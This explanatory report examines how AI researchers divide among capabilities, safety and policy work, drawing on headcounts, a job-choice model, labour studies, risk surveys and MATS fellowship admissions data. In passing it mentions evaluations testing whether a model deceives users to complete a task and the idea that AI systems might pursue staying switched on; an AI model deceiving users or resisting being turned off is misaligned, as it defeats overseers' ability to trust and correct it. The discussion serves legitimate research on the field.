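# How AI researchers sort themselves into capabilities, safety and policy work

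## The choice between capabilities, safety and policy work

People who work on advanced artificial intelligence mostly do capabilities, safety or policy work. Capabilities work is research or engineering that mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety work mainly aims to reduce harm from those systems. Policy work deals with laws, standards and government decisions about AI, from inside or outside government. The skills overlap, so a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning can often choose between training larger models, testing models for dangerous behaviour and advising a regulator.

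Belief is an obvious explanation for which work AI researchers choose, but pay, admissions, hiring and career advice also affect where they end up. Some researchers think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Others consider that danger remote and expect faster progress to do a great deal of good. If the first group goes into safety and the second into capabilities, the result is ideological sorting, in which people with different beliefs or values about AI end up in different jobs. The other factors can produce the same pattern even where belief plays a small part. Whether researchers sort by belief matters for research as well as careers, because a team whose members all see the danger the same way may neglect problems that would matter only if they were wrong.

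### Three kinds of job

A typical capabilities job is engineering on a pretraining team. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The engineer tries to train a better model with the same number of chips. A safety researcher might build evaluations, such as tests of whether a model will deceive its users when deception would help it finish a task. Other safety researchers work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. In policy, an official at the European Union's AI Office might work out what evidence a company has to supply about the risks of a new model.

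Many people in the AI industry don't work on capabilities, safety or policy. Someone outside the safety team at a frontier company, one that trains the most capable models, may well work in sales. The research group Epoch AI analysed job openings at frontier companies and found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

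### Where safety and capabilities overlap

Training on human feedback shows how hard it is to separate safety work from capabilities work. After pretraining, a language model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. To change that, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Researchers who worried about AI risk developed the method to steer models towards what people want, and it does help, since it makes models refuse many harmful requests. The training also makes models follow instructions, which made people willing to pay for them.

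Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, a large fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, argued that "all safety work is capabilities work" in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People often compare capabilities work to an aeroplane's engine and safety work to its steering. Kidd argued that once passengers could trust the plane to land where they wanted, they had a reason to board it, and then a reason to want a faster engine. The only safety research he could imagine without this effect would take place in a sealed laboratory with enormous resources and staff who never leaked anything.

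Kidd was unsure whether human feedback had sped up the field needlessly, and thought somebody else would soon have invented it anyway. Capabilities work also helps safety work. Researchers could not run interesting experiments on debate between AI systems, a proposed way of checking what those systems tell people, until the models were good enough to debate.

"Main aim" is an awkward test because it tracks what people are trying to do and is a poor guide to what their work ends up doing. Two engineers who both make a model follow instructions more reliably could do nearly identical work, yet one would be labelled capabilities and the other safety if their aims differed. This is tolerable in a study of beliefs and careers, which is about people's purposes, but it causes more trouble for anyone who wants to count how many people work in each area.

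### How many people do safety work

About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The comparable total for 2022 was 400. The 2025 figures are sums of estimates for every organisation known to do safety work, 70 technical and 45 non-technical. The number of full-time staff doing safety work at each organisation was estimated from its website.

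The total is probably too low. It leaves out academics who do safety research without calling it that, and many Chinese groups. The list has 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a staff member counted about 18. Other errors inflate the total. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of the most advanced systems.

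The count is weakest for the companies, where it includes 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, suggests that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and gives a rough tally of 3.4% of staff across four companies. Yet other reports have put OpenAI's safety staff at around 200, more than ten times the figure from September 2025, and xAI's at two or three. Hiring cannot explain much of a gap that wide, but definitions can, because tallies differ in which jobs they include among alignment research, attempts to break a model before release, the policing of abusive users and policy advice. The total of 1,100 is therefore best read as an order of magnitude, and it is already becoming outdated, since research fellowships in the field expected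 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone.

### Four ways to get a worried safety team

In a hypothetical survey, eight of the ten people on a company's safety team think AI could cause human extinction, compared with three of ten on its capabilities team. This difference could have arisen in at least four ways.

Worried people may have applied for and accepted the safety jobs while others looked elsewhere, which is self-selection. Or people of every opinion may have applied and the employer picked the worried ones, which is screening. The employer perhaps did this on purpose, or perhaps wanted recruits who already knew the arguments. Recruits may also have arrived with ordinary views and changed their minds on the job, because they watched models misbehave, found their colleagues persuasive, or were uncomfortable believing that their own work was pointless. Finally, the doubters may have joined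 and then left. This is usually a late form of self-selection, since people usually choose to leave, but detecting it requires different records.

A single survey of the two teams cannot distinguish between these histories. Each would need its own evidence:

| Process | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Self-selection at entry | Views of potential applicants before they apply, including those who never do |
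| Screening | Acceptance rates for worried and unworried applicants of similar skill |
| Change of belief on the job | Repeated surveys of the same people, alongside similar people who did not get in |
| Departure | Views that leavers and stayers held when they joined |

Applicants whom a programme narrowly rejects are an especially useful comparison group because they come closest to showing what the successful applicants would have thought and done without the programme.

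The same puzzle has come up in other fields. A 1991 experiment found that economics students cared less about morality than other students. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) point out in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* that this does not show whether less scrupulous people choose economics or economics makes people less scrupulous.

### A rule for choosing between jobs

Economists who study self-selection usually start from a model that A. D. Roy published in 1951, in which workers choose between two occupations according to which would pay them more, given their particular skills. Later versions add whatever else people care about. Applied to AI, a person with both offers takes the safety job if

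safety pay + value of the safety mission > capabilities pay + value of the capabilities mission.

The value of a mission to a person is the pay they would give up to work on it. It can be negative, for instance for someone who thinks capabilities work is dangerous and would want extra pay to do it. A person's mission premium for safety is the value they place on the safety mission minus the value they place on the capabilities mission. They take the safety job if this premium is larger than the pay gap.

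In an example with invented figures, five engineers are each offered a safety job at $200,000 and a capabilities job at $300,000. Capabilities pay then rises to $500,000 while safety pay stays the same.

| Engineer | Mission premium | Choice at a $100,000 gap | Choice at a $300,000 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| B | $60,000 | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| C | $120,000 | Safety | Capabilities |
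| D | $250,000 | Safety | Capabilities |
| E | $600,000 | Safety | Safety |

The safety team shrinks from three people to one, and its average mission premium rises from about $323,000 to $600,000, even though nobody has changed their mind. Someone who surveyed the team before and after would find it far more committed and might wrongly attribute the change to stricter hiring or groupthink.

Roy's point about skill implies that a safety team can lose its strongest people even when they are its most committed. If engineer E is exceptional and the capabilities team offers $900,000, the pay gap becomes $700,000 and E takes the capabilities job too. The mission premium also differs from worry about AI. Two people who both fear extinction can have premiums of opposite sign if one refuses to do capabilities work and the other thinks a careful person does most good on the team that builds the model.

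The rule only describes people who have both offers, and many never do. Many safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Policy jobs often require people to live in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Under the rule, someone who also has a policy offer compares three sums instead of two.

### Evidence from other labour markets

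Testing a rule like this is hard because able people get better offers of every kind. A job with an attractive mission may pay well because it attracts good candidates. To address this, Stern (2004) collected the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received before they accepted one, and compared the offers made to the same person. *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015), lists the study under compensating differentials, which are differences in pay that make up for the pleasant or unpleasant sides of a job. Stern found that jobs that gave more room for science, such as freedom to publish, paid less. The pattern held among non-academic offers alone, but the result depended on comparing each scientist's offers with one another.

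Individual scientists vary widely around these averages. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing, and worked out how much extra pay each would need to give up publishing. Some needed no extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly because it helped them in the job market wanted less than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge, and abler scientists wanted more. The result for abler scientists is mildly encouraging for safety teams that cannot match capabilities pay, if talent and attachment to a mission go together in AI as well.

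Freedom to publish is a perk, though, whereas the worry about capabilities work is that it does harm. Schneider and colleagues studied a closer case, jobs that people regard as immoral. In their model, a worker accepts a job if the wage is at least as good as the alternative after subtracting first the cost of effort and then the worker's aversion to immoral work multiplied by how immoral the job seems. The model predicts that jobs that seem immoral should pay more and go to the people who mind least.

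To check the first prediction, they had 177 Swiss university students rate the immorality of industries that included tobacco, weapons and gambling, and compared the ratings with wages from a national labour survey for 2010 to 2016. After they controlled for age, experience, managerial duties and other characteristics, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived immorality was associated with 14.8% higher hourly pay. They then had research assistants who did not know the hypothesis choose a new list of industries. On that list the premium was 7.4% with students' ratings and 9.1% with ratings from 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland, roughly half to two-thirds of the first estimate. Industries seen as immoral, such as weapons, may still pay more for reasons the study did not measure.

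In laboratory experiments, groups of six participants competed over 15 rounds for work as advisers. In some groups, the job was to recommend an option that benefited a client and a UNICEF malaria fund. In others, it was to recommend the one option in ten that hurt both, while stating in writing that it would save the most children. The dishonest job paid persistently more. Participants who had been more willing to lie in an earlier game got more of the work, but only in the groups where the job was dishonest.

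A second experiment is more relevant to AI. The researchers fixed the total number of jobs, so that turning one down passed it to somebody else, and they let advisers in the harmful job give up some money to reduce the damage. A person who cared only about consequences should have wanted that job. Morally motivated participants were still reluctant to take it, which suggests that they disliked being involved in harm even when they could reduce it. People who took the harmful job paid to reduce the harm more often than people in a parallel, beneficial job paid to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues have no firm explanation for this difference.

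Sorting by taste is looser across a whole economy. Using Swedish administrative data, Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) find that workers differ substantially in which employers they like, apart from pay, and that the resulting sorting is "meaningful but imperfect". Tastes affect where people work, but many people end up somewhere other than where their tastes alone would put them.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply to AI. Many early safety researchers came from effective altruism, a movement whose adherents try to do good as effectively as possible and to choose careers by their consequences. They may join a company they distrust in order to change it, which is the kind of job that participants in the laboratory studies avoided. Capabilities and safety researchers also often work for the same frontier company. Someone who objects to the company itself will avoid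 both teams, so that objection cannot explain why researchers join one team rather than the other.

The bigger difficulty is that the Swiss results depend on broad agreement about which industries are immoral. The students' ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of a representative sample. AI researchers have no such consensus. A capabilities researcher who expects AI to cure diseases can see delay as the immoral choice, and may have turned down better pay elsewhere to work on capabilities.

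## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

In large surveys, most AI researchers say society should give safety research more priority than it does, but few name human extinction when asked what worries them most about AI. This suggests that many researchers approve of safety work without feeling much need to do it themselves.

### Support for more safety research

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Its members Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the first with three outside collaborators, according to the group's *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. By 2023 the share was 70%, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors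 on the Future of AI* (2024).

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) put a similar question to authors from the same two conferences. They contacted 3,030 people in autumn 2019, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% wanted more priority for safety. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2016 one, which was 21 points lower, because the team had changed the definition of safety research. In 2016 it meant work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving their capabilities. In 2019 it meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which are goals few engineers would oppose.

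Wording cannot explain the whole rise, though. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave some respondents the old definition and others a version that added work on bias as an example. The two groups gave much the same answers, and the 70% figure combines them. It is harder to tell whether individual researchers changed their minds, because each survey drew mainly on people who had recently published. Newcomers to the field may have brought different views while older researchers kept theirs.

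Even the old definition was broad. Its examples included policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI, so a researcher could want more safety work without thinking about extinction.

Another question from 2023 bears more directly on career choice. Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher with these views might support a colleague's move into alignment without making the same move.

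Respondents also disagreed about whether faster progress would be good. About 35% would feel most optimistic if AI progress slowed over the next five years, 38% if it sped up, and 27% if it continued at the same speed.

### The risk of extinction as a probability

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading conferences and journals. The team found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They received 2,778 responses (15%). Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

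| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are not quite coherent. Loss of control is only one way AI could bring about such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each question, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap, because the 2022 survey produced the same medians, 5% and 10%. Perhaps mentioning a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

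Answers also varied widely, and the means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave large numbers. In a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, one in ten respondents put at least a 25% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction.

In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace responds to the concern that frightened researchers may have been more likely to reply. Respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. That is good evidence that the sample was not packed with activists. It also casts a little doubt on the 5% figure, because people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else.

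Respondents may also type "5%" when they mean something far smaller. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a person who means one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates. This makes it unlikely that the typical respondent thinks the risk is negligible, but it doesn't show that they have a settled view.

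### Worries in researchers' own words

A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 without asking for probabilities (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from those with AI papers in an online archive, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Along with multiple-choice questions, the team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and provided an empty box for the answer.

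They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. No single worry dominated, and the most common was malicious use at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk was at 3.4%, about a third as common as malicious use.

The low figure depends partly on how the team drew the categories. "Alignment and control" accounted for a further 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment" for 1.0%. The team's example of disempowerment is a respondent who feared that humans would eventually lose power to increasingly capable AI, which is close to what AI Impacts asked about. Together, the three categories would hold up to 8.4% of answers and rank fourth, though some answers may appear in more than one category, and some alignment worries concern ordinary failures. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in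 *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement.

Karanam also reports that the 3% figure was about the same in academia and industry. If belief in existential risk drew people into companies or kept them out, the two groups should differ. But "industry" covers everything from frontier companies to firms that use AI to sort parcels, and it combines safety and capabilities teams, so this comparison could easily have missed such an effect.

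Views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, divided researchers more sharply. About half the London respondents thought AGI inevitable. Of that half, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So among researchers who expect AGI, some fear it and others want it sooner, and these two groups would presumably want different jobs.

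### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, and all expect AI-generated propaganda to ruin the next election. A survey team that asks them for the probability of extinction will report a median of 5%, while a team that asks for their greatest worry will report that nobody mentioned extinction.

Real researchers disagree more than this, but the example shows why the two results don't conflict. People answering a probability question have to consider extinction and can't add that something else is more pressing, while people answering an open-ended question have to choose a concern and are likely to choose a harm that has already begun. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, false information also ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

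These answers are still somewhat hard to reconcile, because a 5% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and someone who weighed dangers that way would struggle to rank deepfakes higher. Many respondents must either be unsure of their 5% estimate or weigh dangers differently. Some may also have had milder outcomes in mind, since AI Impacts acknowledges that the question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and that respondents sometimes wrote in other harms.

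The open question is probably a better predictor of who will apply for a safety job, because it shows what people worry about without prompting. Many of those who say 5% may think about extinction only when asked.

### The dispute over wording

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts surveys ask for forecasts, which they say treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They argue that this approach reveals little about how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks might be. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

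Grace's FAQ, which appeared after the London team had released early results, defends the forecasts and criticizes the London survey. Many people had assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and Grace argues that even unreliable guesses are enough to refute that. Grace also argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, whether or not anyone writes them down. Grace says that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts, that it reports no effort to measure bias from non-response, and that the team apparently threw out a fifth of the completed surveys.

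The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis, which required a completed survey and a "yes" on the consent form. AI Impacts calculated its 15% rate differently, by counting everyone who entered any answer, and 14% finished. On comparable measures, the AI Impacts response rate was two to three times as high. That is a real advantage, although 85% of the people it contacted did not respond.

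The complaint that forecasts hide disagreement is weak, because Grace and colleagues publish the spread of answers and emphasize it. The complaint about framing has more force, since a few words about loss of control doubled the median. But the London question is also framed in a way that affects its results, because it leaves out any worry that a respondent ranks second, and extinction could rank second for many of them.

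AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace promised the results soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) put the extinction question to 241 language models and still compared their answers with human answers from 2023. The newest large samples therefore date from 2023 and the summer of 2024. AI has advanced a long way since then, so more recent evidence would help.

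### How safety researchers differ from other experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, directly compared safety researchers with academics and industry engineers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

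| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
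| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers responded differently from academics and industry engineers to most of these statements, while the latter two groups gave similar responses. Safety researchers also had the most faith in existing methods, so they differ from their colleagues partly in how far they think current AI can develop. People in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

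Judging by Field's percentages, only about 86 people stated their job, of whom eight were safety researchers and 14 worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the study. With groups this small, a gap of a point and a half is probably real, but a gap of a few tenths could easily be chance.

Field also tested how well respondents knew the ideas behind safety research. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The figure for academics was 70%. "Scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, was unfamiliar to 58% of all respondents. Safety researchers knew these ideas better but knew less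 about some standard machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields.

People who knew the safety ideas tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having encountered the arguments. But the link is often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of –0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about safety and people in safety jobs learn the vocabulary at work.

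Field's survey included an experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Russell on alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly have more effect than the news article. Five minutes of reading is a weak intervention, and only 87 people got past this stage. Still, if ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, a passage by a leading expert should have changed some opinions.

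### A self-selected audience at Harvard

A poll at a public lecture shows how far a self-selected audience can differ from a whole field. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience before and after the talk and matched the answers of 89 people.

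Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate of the risk was about 50%, ten times the AI Impacts median. Kestin and Soares had asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates, and the polls were more than two years of AI progress apart. But the audience was also unusually likely to agree, before the talk, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of the audience, 93% agreed, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who were given the same sentence in a 2024 survey.

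The median rose to about 70% afterwards. That overstates the change, because respondents chose from broad bands and the median moved up a whole band. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Some of the newcomers may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, but the pattern fits Field's result, in which experts barely changed their views.

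People at AI research conferences are also self-selected. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could bias researchers towards low estimates, since a person who expects AI to kill everyone has a good reason not to build it. The 5% median describes people who entered the field and stayed. Surveys of published authors leave out those who never entered it or left, so their views are unknown.

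### Does belief decide the job, or the job the belief?

Some researchers say their convictions would affect where they work. When Zhang and colleagues asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on them. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's computer vision work for the US Defense Department, and Google chose not to renew the contract. However, signing a petition is much easier than leaving a job, and survey respondents risk nothing by saying they would resign.

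A rough calculation suggests that fear of catastrophe alone leads few people into safety work. AI Impacts contacted about 18,500 researchers in 2023. If one in ten of them put a 25% chance or more on an outcome as bad as extinction, about 1,850 authors from a single year held that view. In 2025, technical safety organisations employed roughly 600 people. Even if all 600 came from the worried group, two-thirds of that group would be working on something else. This calculation assumes that casual survey answers reflect real beliefs, and the count of 600 is probably too low, but only large errors in both would reverse the result.

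Jobs may shape beliefs as well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could improve itself fast enough to cause explosive growth. Company researchers may have been more confident because they had seen stronger models before the public did. They may also have joined because they already expected such growth, or come to believe in it because it would make their work momentous and their shares valuable. The interviews took place at one point in time, so they cannot separate these explanations.

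Twenty of the 25 nonetheless named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People can evidently work at companies that are trying to automate AI research even if they consider this one of the gravest dangers in their field.

### Why worried researchers keep building

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has had off-the-record conversations of about an hour each with researchers at frontier AI companies. In June 2026, Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that nearly all of them expected AI to displace many workers within a few years, and that most had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old. Sun also said it is not uncommon for researchers at these companies to put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 10%.

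The most common reason they gave for continuing was the hope that AI could end disease and make goods so cheap that nobody would need a tedious job. They thought this was worth the disruption on the way. Larger surveys suggest that such mixed feelings are normal. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 48% of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

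Others told Sun that somebody would build the technology whatever they did. They reasoned that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, Google and xAI would continue, so a careful person might as well stay and make the product safer. But in the laboratory experiments on immoral work, morally motivated participants were reluctant to take such work. Sun's interviewees may differ from those participants, or they may have found the argument more persuasive once they were employed.

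Sun also knows young workers who looked for jobs at AI companies because they feared that people without shares in frontier AI would end up in a "permanent underclass". A friend of Sun's, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early to join AI companies. In the job-choice rule from the previous section, this fear adds to the value of company pay, and it grows with how powerful a person expects AI to become. The same expectation may also strengthen their desire to make AI safe.

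Sun thinks status matters as well. Start-up founders and investors use "doomer" as an insult for people who want to slow AI down, and Sun argues that this puts impressionable young people off safety work. She thinks the stigma is weaker inside frontier companies, where plenty of doomers work. Qureshi, who hosted the conversation, adds in a summary that technical safety research seems less affected by the stigma, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

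Sun interviewed friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, and doesn't say how many people gave each reason. The people she interviewed had also already taken the job, so they would want to justify their choice. Her interviews are good evidence that some people who work on frontier AI are worried about it, but weaker evidence of why they started.

### What would settle the question

None of these surveys follows the same researchers through a change of job. AI Impacts mostly contacts new authors each time. Field, Sun and the London team each questioned people about their views during a single period. Zhang and colleagues included some people who had taken part in the 2016 survey, but used the answers to describe researchers' attitudes in 2019. They called for studies that track the same people over time.

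The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions a standing group of specialists, comes closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the panel's spring 2026 round, in which members predicted, among other things, when AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks. To separate belief from job, such a panel would also have to ask members how dangerous they think AI is, record where they work, and wait for enough of them to change jobs.

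The panel would also need to recruit from frontier companies, which is difficult. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, included only nine people who worked at one. Starting the panel with students would be better still, because many researchers have already chosen among capabilities, safety and policy work by the time they publish at NeurIPS.

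## Admission to the MATS fellowship and applicants' views on AI risk

Application forms record what people thought before they entered a field, and they include people who never got in. The best example is from the MATS fellowship, where mentors in summer 2026 picked 15% of the applicants whose ranking of AI risks was closest to MATS's own and 4% of those whose ranking was furthest from it. Mentors may have been screening for belief, but the association is weak, and the ranking may measure knowledge or skill as much as conviction.

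### How MATS chose fellows in summer 2026

The figures come from an analysis of MATS data published online in May 2026 with no named author. Its overview, MATS (2026), introduces 31 short studies meant to help design the next round of admissions. The technical notes mention a type of file programmers use to instruct Anthropic's model Claude, so an AI system probably did some of the work. The tables are more trustworthy than the commentary. For example, the commentary in MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* says that the bottom three-fifths of applicants on a skills score "essentially never" reach the final stage, but the table shows that between 16% and 31% of them did.

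About 2,200 people applied to the MATS fellowship. They described their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and a model then scored the remaining applicants' materials against written criteria. Most had chosen the empirical track, which involves running experiments on AI systems. Their skills score was weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Roughly the top 600 advanced to the final stage, along with others who qualified in other ways, such as by doing well on a coding test. These finalists applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants.

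The skills score had no separate term for beliefs or motives, but it rewarded related research experience. MATS multiplied the research-skills part by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants both scored 4 for research skills and 3 for everything else, the one with directly relevant experience would get 3.5 in total and the one with distant experience would get 2.7. This rule would benefit someone who took up safety research years ago, whether out of worry about AI or out of curiosity.

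Most of the analysis counts applicants as successful if at least one mentor ranked them, and 189 were ranked. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort) warns that being ranked is different from getting an offer, because the number of places limits offers but not rankings.

### The risk-ranking score

The application form also asked people to rank a set of AI risks. MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking, and called the result a theory-of-change score. A theory of change is an account of how someone's work is supposed to bring about the result they want. MATS does not give the reference ranking in its analysis, so a high score does not necessarily mean that an applicant feared human extinction.

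MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the applicants into fifths by their scores:

| Applicants by risk-ranking score | Average score | Share ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The share rises with each higher fifth, but mentors ranked only 15% of the people in the highest fifth, and the two lowest fifths supplied about 40 of the successful applicants. These figures imply that selection raised the average score by about eight points, from roughly 69 among all applicants to 77 among those whom mentors ranked.

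MATS summarises the link between applicants' risk-ranking scores and whether a mentor ranked them with an AUC of 0.646. This means that about 65% of the time, a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked would have a higher risk-ranking score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. The figure would be 50% for a score that predicted no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one.

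The correlation between the score and being ranked was 0.139, so the score accounts for about 2% of the variance in who was ranked (0.139² ≈ 0.019). This understates the link because so few applicants were ranked. Even if the 189 ranked applicants had been the 189 with the highest scores, the correlation would have been only about 0.56, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. The AUC does not have this problem, and it also indicates a modest link.

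The skills score was a better predictor, and a simple count of past safety activities was close to useless:

| Measure | AUC, all applicants | AUC, finalists on the empirical track |
|---|---|---|
| Skills score | 0.712 | 0.678 |
| Risk-ranking score | 0.646 | 0.612 |
| Length of involvement in AI safety | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Number of kinds of safety activity | 0.525 | 0.518 |

MATS concludes that the risk-ranking score predicts success mostly before the final stage, because people with low scores tend to drop out earlier. The evidence for this is weak. Most of the score's link with success remains among finalists, with the AUC falling only from 0.646 to 0.612. The margins of error also overlap, and the finalists in the comparison all came from one track.

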